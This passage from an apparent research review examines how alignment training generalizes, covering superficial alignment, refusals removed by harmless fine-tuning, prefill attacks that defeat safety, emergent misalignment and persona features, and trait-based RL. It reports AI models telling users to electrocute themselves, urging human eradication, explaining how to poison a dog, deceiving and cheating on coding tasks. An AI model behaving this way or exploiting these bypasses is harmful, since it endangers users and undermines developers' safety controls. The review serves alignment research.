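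Execution could explain some of the remaining difference. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks without a positive result from midtraining and repeatedly damaged their model's abilities. Results on most of their safety tests eventually improved after they started from an earlier checkpoint, planned the reason behind each document in detail, and rewrote the drafts aggressively. They didn't test these changes separately. A failure with one set of documents is therefore weak evidence against the method. Successes that depend on this much adjustment are also weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

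One of OpenAI's findings fits the explanation view less well. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories of misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on stories of well-behaved AIs. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after chat and preference training, their model with extra documents about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient, so that the model learns good behavior faster in later training. If so, part of the benefit credited to good reasons may come from exposure to the problem itself.

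## The case that alignment training changes only the surface

The superficial alignment hypothesis casts doubt on whether alignment data can teach a model anything important, which is a premise of the arguments for both variety and explanation. On this view, the model that advises against forging a landlord's signature had already learned in pretraining what forgery is, why people object to it and how a careful adviser writes, and alignment training only got it to answer that way.

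Researchers use "superficial" for three different claims: alignment needs little data, it changes little in the model, and later training easily removes it. Each claim could be true without the others, though evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the rest.

None of these three claims implies that good behavior will fail in unseen situations. Suppose a pretrained model already estimates how harmful each request is, and alignment training only sets the level above which it refuses. A few examples could set that level, only one number would change, and a little further training could move it back. All three claims would be true, yet the model would refuse correctly in every new situation where its estimate of harm was accurate. Resetting the level wouldn't help where the estimate was wrong.

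### How little data is enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts and responses. The researchers took 750 of these from question-and-answer forums, wikiHow and a creative writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wanted the prompts to be varied and the answers to share a uniform, helpful style. The dataset is close to 1,000 situations with one example of each, so someone who thinks variety matters would also have expected the training to work well.

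People compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer it to the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. This was striking in 2023 for a model trained without reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer to unfamiliar prompts. They graded 50 answers by hand, and six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. Of 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, four failed. The two rates are too close to tell apart with so few answers. The unfamiliar prompts were new in format, though, and didn't require a new kind of moral judgment.

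LIMA did less well on safety. Its training data included 13 harmful or malicious requests, paired with answers that refused at least part of the request and explained why. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to use it. It was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit.

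The team then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Increasing the amount of Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold made no difference.

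Zhou and colleagues conclude that diversity and quality matter more than quantity. The comparison with wikiHow supports this only weakly because, as they acknowledge, the two sources also differ in other ways. The last result is also hard to explain if each prompt counts as a separate situation, since the extra data consisted of new questions. Those questions may have covered new topics without changing what a good answer required.

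Filling a specific gap helped much more. LIMA's training data contained no conversations with several turns, and 15 of the model's 42 replies in test conversations failed. With 30 sample conversations added to the original 1,000 examples, only one of 46 replies failed. It seems unlikely that the model learned to converse from 30 examples, so it probably already had most of the ability.

### Aligning a model with a prompt

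In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted pretrained models instead of fine-tuning them. The prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, described a helpful and responsible assistant and included three sample questions with carefully styled answers. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond.

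AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, rating those to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, such as helpfulness, and those to 200 harmful prompts on safety.

| Model | Method | Safety | Average of all six scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Question in a simple template | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | Prompt with three examples | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | Prompt with eight examples | 4.97 | 4.37 |
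| Llama 2 7B | Meta's alignment training | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | Question in a simple template | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompt with one example | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompt with three examples | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's alignment training | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The single example in the 70B test was about renewable energy. The prompt contained no demonstration of declining a harmful request, but the safety score still rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The description of the assistant did mention harmlessness and the option to refuse, so the model had a stated policy to follow. A strong pretrained model evidently doesn't need to see many situations to handle direct requests like these.

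Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing alignment training with prompts in general. They think fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

### Style improves before substance

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the early evidence came from chatbot tests, which depend heavily on style. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 percent of new problems and the mathematics model 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o, following LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24 percent. It evidently favored conversational answers even when they were wrong.

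The team also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the team added more. Across several tasks, accuracy followed a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task.

A similar gap could exist in moral behavior. A few hundred examples might teach a model to sound principled, and a judge that reads only its answers could easily mistake this for good judgment. But the mathematics result doesn't show that more data improves transfer, because the test problems were the same kind as the training problems.

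### How few words change

Lin and colleagues also measured how much alignment training changes a model's choice of words. They took answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and checked, at each token, what the pretrained version would have chosen after the same preceding text. The pretrained model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7 percent of the time, and the token was among its top three choices 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the larger differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", or in words of refusal and caution. These differences became rarer later in the answer.

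These percentages understate the effect of training, because the pretrained model predicts each word from the aligned model's words so far. If an aligned model begins with "Don't sign it" where the pretrained one would have begun with "Sign it", the two might choose the same word at almost every later position, even though they would have given the user opposite advice.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that fixing the first few words of a pretrained model's answers can prevent most harmful answers. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the team made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

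Conversely, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma's aligned version almost never answered these instructions harmfully, but they did so more than 50 percent of the time when the team supplied enough of the opening of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training data. People who write example responses don't normally start a harmful answer and then stop to refuse. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

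The training data thus lacked one kind of situation, a half-written harmful answer. The team added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the answer and often made the model more robust to common attacks, so better coverage can evidently make a shallow behavior deeper.

Other training methods can also have a deeper effect. Curriculum learning presents training data in stages, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of DPO. This version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

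A model can continue a harmful answer even though the information needed to stop may be present in its internal state throughout. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to distinguish from a model's internal state as the answer gets longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn.

### Isolating the shallow part

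Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of alignment they could reproduce by changing only a model's last step. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x). A final matrix W then converts this list into a score for every possible next token. The team left the pretrained model's f unchanged and learned only a correction to the matrix:

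scores = (W + ΔW) × f(x)

They chose ΔW to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the aligned version, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They call whatever a model can gain this way superficial knowledge, because the layers that relate words to each other stay the same.

The table compares this correction with LIMA's data, Lin and colleagues' prompt and Meta's full alignment training. Lower is better for toxicity and unsafe answers.

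| Llama 2 model | Mathematics accuracy | Toxicity | Unsafe answers | Truthful and informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, pretrained | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B, LIMA data | 0.058 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 7B, prompt | 0.049 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 7B, shallow correction | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B, full alignment | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 13B, pretrained | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
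| 13B, LIMA data | 0.114 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 13B, prompt | 0.177 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 13B, shallow correction | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B, full alignment | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The shallow correction reproduced the whole improvement in safety and toxicity. It reproduced only 53 percent of the improvement in mathematics for the 7B model and 62 percent for the 13B model. For truthfulness, the shares were 94 and 67 percent. In one mathematics answer, the corrected model copied the aligned model's orderly layout and got every subtotal right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

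Changing the final matrix can make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones only if the pretrained model's f(x) already differs between the two. The refusals should then extend to new requests wherever f(x) reliably differs in this way. The change could fail to separate cases that the model represents as alike, such as Bakman and colleagues' two kinds of question about keeping data.

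The safety result may partly be due to an easy test. Full alignment scored zero on both safety measures, so they couldn't reveal any remaining difference between it and the shallow correction.

The claim that alignment takes little data needs to be tested separately from the claim that it changes the model little. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of the 7B model's answers that were unsafe from 66 to 84 percent. A small change to the model was enough for safety, but this small dataset didn't produce that change. Chen and colleagues found it by imitating a model that had already been through extensive alignment training.

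### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with the length of a computer program. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For a target score δ, the paper defines

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

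C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use θ, the weights of a pretrained model

The amount of information a model contains about a task is the difference between the length of the program needed to do the task without the model and the length needed with it. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long, since it would have to understand English. With a good language model available, a short prompt might be enough.

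No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so the team built short programs and recorded how well they worked. Some contained a compressed prompt, some a compressed set of training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and some a small set of extra weights. Each program's length is an upper limit on the true complexity.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best results on following precise instructions required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

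The team also compared models before and after the companies' post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training had made existing abilities much easier to reach, though part of the effect may come from its data, which included training examples for the same tasks.

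This definition resolves the disagreement between LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues. A task can have low complexity at a moderate target score and much higher complexity at a very high one, so a few examples can help a lot while thousands more still bring improvement. The definition also weakens one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. On mathematics, correcting the final matrix gave a longer and less accurate program than other methods did, so its failure there doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacked the ability.

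A short program even gives some reason to expect good generalization. By a standard result in learning theory, if a program of b bits is fitted to N randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − α its error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds its error rate on those N by at most

√((b × ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2N))

For 4,358 bits, 100,000 examples and α = 0.05, this bound is about 0.12. For 10 million bits, it is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. A small change to the model is therefore easier to trust on new examples than a large one with the same training error.

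However, the guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of situation. If the data consists entirely of refusals, the shortest program with no errors may refuse every request. The team also didn't measure any safety task, so the number of bits good conduct takes is still unknown.

### How easily later training removes it

The claim that alignment is easily lost has the most direct experimental support. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to return to their pretraining behavior during further fine-tuning. This tendency was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining.

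Later training can weaken safety even when the data contains nothing harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within a few steps. In some cases, safety held for several steps and then failed suddenly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training affects only the first words of a response or only a few of the model's weights.

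Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how much prior safety training protects against this. They started with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave some copies extra safety training, and then fine-tuned all of them on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions the models complied with.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
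| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 |

About forty times as much safety data gave only modest protection. The 10,000 examples were all explicit refusals of harmful requests from one dataset, so the experiment does not show whether safety training on more varied situations would have lasted longer.

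The models' skills declined less than their safety, though the difference is clearer in Qwen. The Llama model trained on 256 safety examples fell from 66.5 to 52.5 percent on MMLU after further training on the 100 harmless examples, a serious loss of general ability. The corresponding Qwen model lost only about three points, but its refusals collapsed almost as completely as Llama's.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the later training is done. When the team used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the ordinary Llama chat model complied with only 2.4 percent of harmful instructions after 100 examples, compared with 75.4 percent after full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA was 44.8 percent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that studies differ in such settings,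 which makes their results hard to compare. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that the effect of longer training is also uncertain, since one team found slightly less harm after more passes through the data and another found more.

### Lost behavior can come back quickly

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning overrides the tendency to refuse without erasing it. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers, they still found the signal for refusal, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. Replacing the final layer's state with the one from before the fine-tuning restored 96.9 percent of the model's original preference for refusing. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word.

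Recovery also took few examples. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after training on the 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" lowered harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama model trained with 10,000 safety examples. But Qi and colleagues found that a similar opening also works on pretrained models, so this drop doesn't prove that anything from the safety training survived.

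*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a better test of this. The team gave models safety training of different lengths, reversed it until their safety returned to its original level, and then trained them to be safe again. Models with longer initial training improved faster the second time. Even after the reversal, they gave the original safe answers a higher probability than a model that had never trained on them. So a model can lose a behavior while keeping some of what it learned.

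Bad behavior was fragile too. A few steps of good training removed it, and a little bad training quickly brought it back.

Further training can easily remove aligned behavior, but that isn't evidence that the behavior transfers poorly to strange requests from users, since a request doesn't change the model's weights. This loss matters when a developer later trains the model for coding or other skills, or when customers fine-tune it. The content of the alignment training may also affect how long the behavior lasts, as in de la Fuente and Conmy's test of explanatory documents.

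### Varied answers to the same requests

Variety in the answers can also help. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* compares four refusal datasets, which range from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. Models trained on more varied refusals became safer. They also lost safety more slowly during later fine-tuning, on both harmful and harmless data, even when compared with narrowly trained models at the same level of safety.

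The paper's theory describes a pull back toward earlier behavior that is stronger when the model's answers are more uniform. In a simplified case where changing one token's score leaves the others alone, the pull on the next token is

pull = −a × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σ qⱼ²

where a is the probability of an aligned answer, pᵢ is the share of aligned answers that continue with token i, and qⱼ is the same for misaligned answers. A negative value pulls toward misalignment.

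Suppose a is 0.9 and misaligned answers start with one of ten equally common tokens. If aligned answers always start with the same token, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they also start with one of ten equally common tokens, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The team couldn't measure this pull directly in a large model, but the experimental results fit what it would produce.

This result supports varying the responses rather than the situations, which never changed. Some of the benefit could also come from explanation rather than variety, since a model's own safe answers probably contain reasons and alternatives that a one-sentence refusal lacks.

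### A small change can have broad effects

The best reply to the surface view accepts much of its evidence. A pretrained model was trained on text by many kinds of people and may be able to imitate all of them. Alignment training could make one kind of person's behavior the default with few examples and a small change to the model, and that default could still hold across a very broad range of situations.

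*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on one narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or solving mathematics problems, and the models became able to follow other instructions too. The ten safety examples that Guo and colleagues used also had a broad effect, restoring refusals on a test that covered 11 categories of harm.

If alignment training changes only the surface, the number of situations matters less for building good behavior than for making sure that training selects the right behavior. A small change can generalize widely and still be the wrong one. LIMA's examples, for instance, may have made Llama 2 more willing to help everyone, including people with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.

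Most of the evidence that safety training is superficial comes from direct harmful requests to a chatbot, where the first few words of the reply largely determine the outcome. An agent sorting a company's email may take many harmless steps before it has a chance to misbehave, and no standard opening would determine what it does. In Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots, which are settings like this, fuller ethical reasoning in the demonstrations made a large difference.

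A supporter of the surface view could answer that the model already knew how to reason this way and only learned to do so by default, which may well be true. But "style" would then include whether a model considers the people it might harm before it acts, and a developer would still need to find out which training data makes it do so in new situations.

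## Does training teach a new behavior or select one the model already has?

The variety view and the surface view differ on how much data good behavior needs. A model that has to learn from scratch how to stay honest under pressure should need training on many situations. But if it can already imitate honest people, training only has to make that character the default, and examples from a single domain might be enough. The clearest evidence on whether training selects an existing behavior comes from training that made models behave worse.

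### Broad misconduct from narrow data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humans (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

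*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20 percent of responses to eight selected questions and 6 percent of responses to a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The most informative control presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model apparently generalized something the original examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

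This training set had thousands of examples of roughly one situation, in which a programmer asks for help and gets code that can harm them. Bad behavior, at least, can generalize broadly from training on few situations.

How far it spreads depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehavior, their score is

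Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise, from 20 to 100 percent. The average score over all datasets and behaviors was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.2 for four smaller Qwen and Gemma models. The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts but good answers, and training on these versions had almost no effect.

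Qwen3.8 may have scored near zero because the training changed too little of the model, rather than because the model is robust. The team used LoRA, and because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the added matrices reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped almost seven points on capability tests. The team ran each combination only once. Even so, the same data clearly changed some models much more than others, so the examples alone don't determine how broadly the trained behavior generalizes.

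### A character learned in pretraining

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice strengthens malicious characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, because imitating them makes the bad advice more probable. Under this explanation, strengthening these characters also makes their other behavior more likely.

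Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. Suppose that before training, a malicious assistant is a million times less likely than a careful one, and that each insecure answer is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. The odds of a malicious assistant then double with every example and are about even after 20. If the user wants the insecure code for a course, a careful assistant would supply it too, so the examples don't change the odds.

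A third character, who sabotages code but is otherwise decent, would fit the insecure code equally well. The training data can't distinguish this character from the malicious one, so which one the model adopts depends on which is more familiar from pretraining. On this account, the behavior generalizes broadly because people in human writing who knowingly harm others in one way tend to harm them in other ways too.

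The OpenAI team first checked that the effect wasn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

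A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after the same training, so the loss of a thin layer of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also made a reasoning model misaligned, even though a reward conveys far less information than a written answer. References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some of the resulting models.

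Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each active on particular kinds of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. They then added each one to the original model's internal state to see whether the model's behavior changed.

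The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. A rise in its activation also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activation rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

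Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining.

These experiments mostly look for the characters after bad training, but Nadaf looked for them beforehand, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in its internal state to find a small set of directions for each of four domains. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared directions from the model's internal state throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent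 to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to a model that had not had this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the model already had what the bad training used. It is weaker evidence for a separate evil character, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the model may have lost the ability to play a bad adviser of any kind. In another of Nadaf's tests, the security-course control didn't work as it had for GPT-4o. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8 percent) as those trained on plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

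### One character or many nearby habits?

The strongest challenge to the persona account is *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). If bad training switched the model to an evil character, the model should be about equally bad everywhere. The team tested this with 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They took the model as it was before the bad training and measured how far its internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the bad training data.

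After the bad training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before the training. The −0.73 comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well than this.

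The form of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment from bad medical advice shared almost nothing with the one from insecure code. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, when it should have made the model safer if both models had adopted the same character.

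These results rule out a simple switch to one evil character. Consistent with this, Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates of misalignment and found that in 68 percent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehavior. But the persona account doesn't require a single switch. Wang and colleagues found ten relevant features, several related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different mixtures of them.

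Both sides also agree that the result depends largely on what the model was like before the bad training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this too, reporting that the internal states of pretrained and chat models on a test question before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be.

This disagreement affects the choice of training data. If a trained behavior weakens as situations become less like the training examples, a developer can extend its reach by adding more dissimilar situations. If training selects a character that acts the same way everywhere, more situations would add little. Nadaf tested something close to this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of one. Judges rated 26.9 percent of the answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for the single-domain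 models, but this difference could easily be due to chance. One mixture of only two domains reached 41 percent.

The log-probability the model gave to misaligned answers, a more sensitive measure, rose by 128.2 after training on four domains together and by 115.6 when Nadaf instead added the weight changes from four single-domain models. This difference reversed when the measure also accounted for the probability of good answers. If variety helps bad behavior spread, this experiment suggests the effect is modest.

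### Training for good traits

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, from medicine and law to creative writing and games.

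In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before a visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good response looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few charging robots and plans for what to do if it fails. The grader set the reward using criteria specific to each conversation.

The team replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL training mixture with these conversations. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the ordinary mixture. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

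The more important tests were 53 independent evaluations of deception, cheating on tasks, safety, health advice and related behavior. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, but the average improvement across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The benefit in ordinary use may therefore be smaller than the overall average.

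In another run, the 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points, and did significantly worse on one. The table shows four tests unrelated to health, where 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the gap between the baseline and 1.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Share of gap closed |
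| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |

The improvement in general misalignment could be due to chance, but the other three improvements are significant. Training on medical conversations probably taught the model not to cheat on coding tasks because it already connects the two through something like honesty about what it has achieved.

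The team also trained a model on every domain except health and science. It improved on health and mental-health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all domains. Together, the two runs make it unlikely that the gains depended on training in the same domain as the test.

### What drove the gains

The improvement depended on what the training rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same new conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Both runs used the same number and variety of situations, so variety had no measurable effect unless the reward favored the right behavior in those situations.

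This result also complicates the case for training on explanations. The grader used written criteria, but the model received only a score, so it improved without any training text that explained why a response was right. The model may have generated the reasons itself, since it could reason before answering and the reward favored answers that reflected good judgment.

More frequent refusals explain part of the gains. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11. But seven of those evaluations measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it was close to zero for scheming and for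 deception in written reasoning.

The data also suggests that different kinds of good behavior have some causes of their own, though they may share a common tendency. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. The main common factor explained 28 percent of the variation, which is more than chance would produce.

### Resistance to later harmful training

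Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They compared this model with one that had not been through RL. The table shows how much each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | No RL | Beneficial-trait RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
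| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned much of the bad medical behavior, but far less of it spread to other areas than in the comparison model. It may have taken on a character more like a decent assistant with one bad habit. But the comparison model had no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. An ordinary RL run from the baseline with the same amount of compute would settle this.

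The team did use that baseline to test resistance to harmful instructions. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model hadn't become less responsive to instructions in general.

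### One domain is not one situation

The health-only result is good evidence that training doesn't need to cover many domains, but it doesn't establish that a few situations are enough. Health conversations can be about an invented citation, a dangerous plan to stop medication, or a patient who demands a definite diagnosis, and these call for different decisions. No run varied the number of situations while holding the amount of data constant.

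A supporter of the variety view could therefore accept the whole result and argue that the model met enough different tests of honesty within medicine to learn a general rule, while the medical details were irrelevant variation. The experiments on bad advice have the same limitation, because Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 diverse questions in each domain. Training on insecure code is closer to training on a single situation, and in their experiments it caused less misalignment than bad advice did. They attribute the difference to how they produced the data, but variety could also have contributed.

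### When a few good examples don't spread

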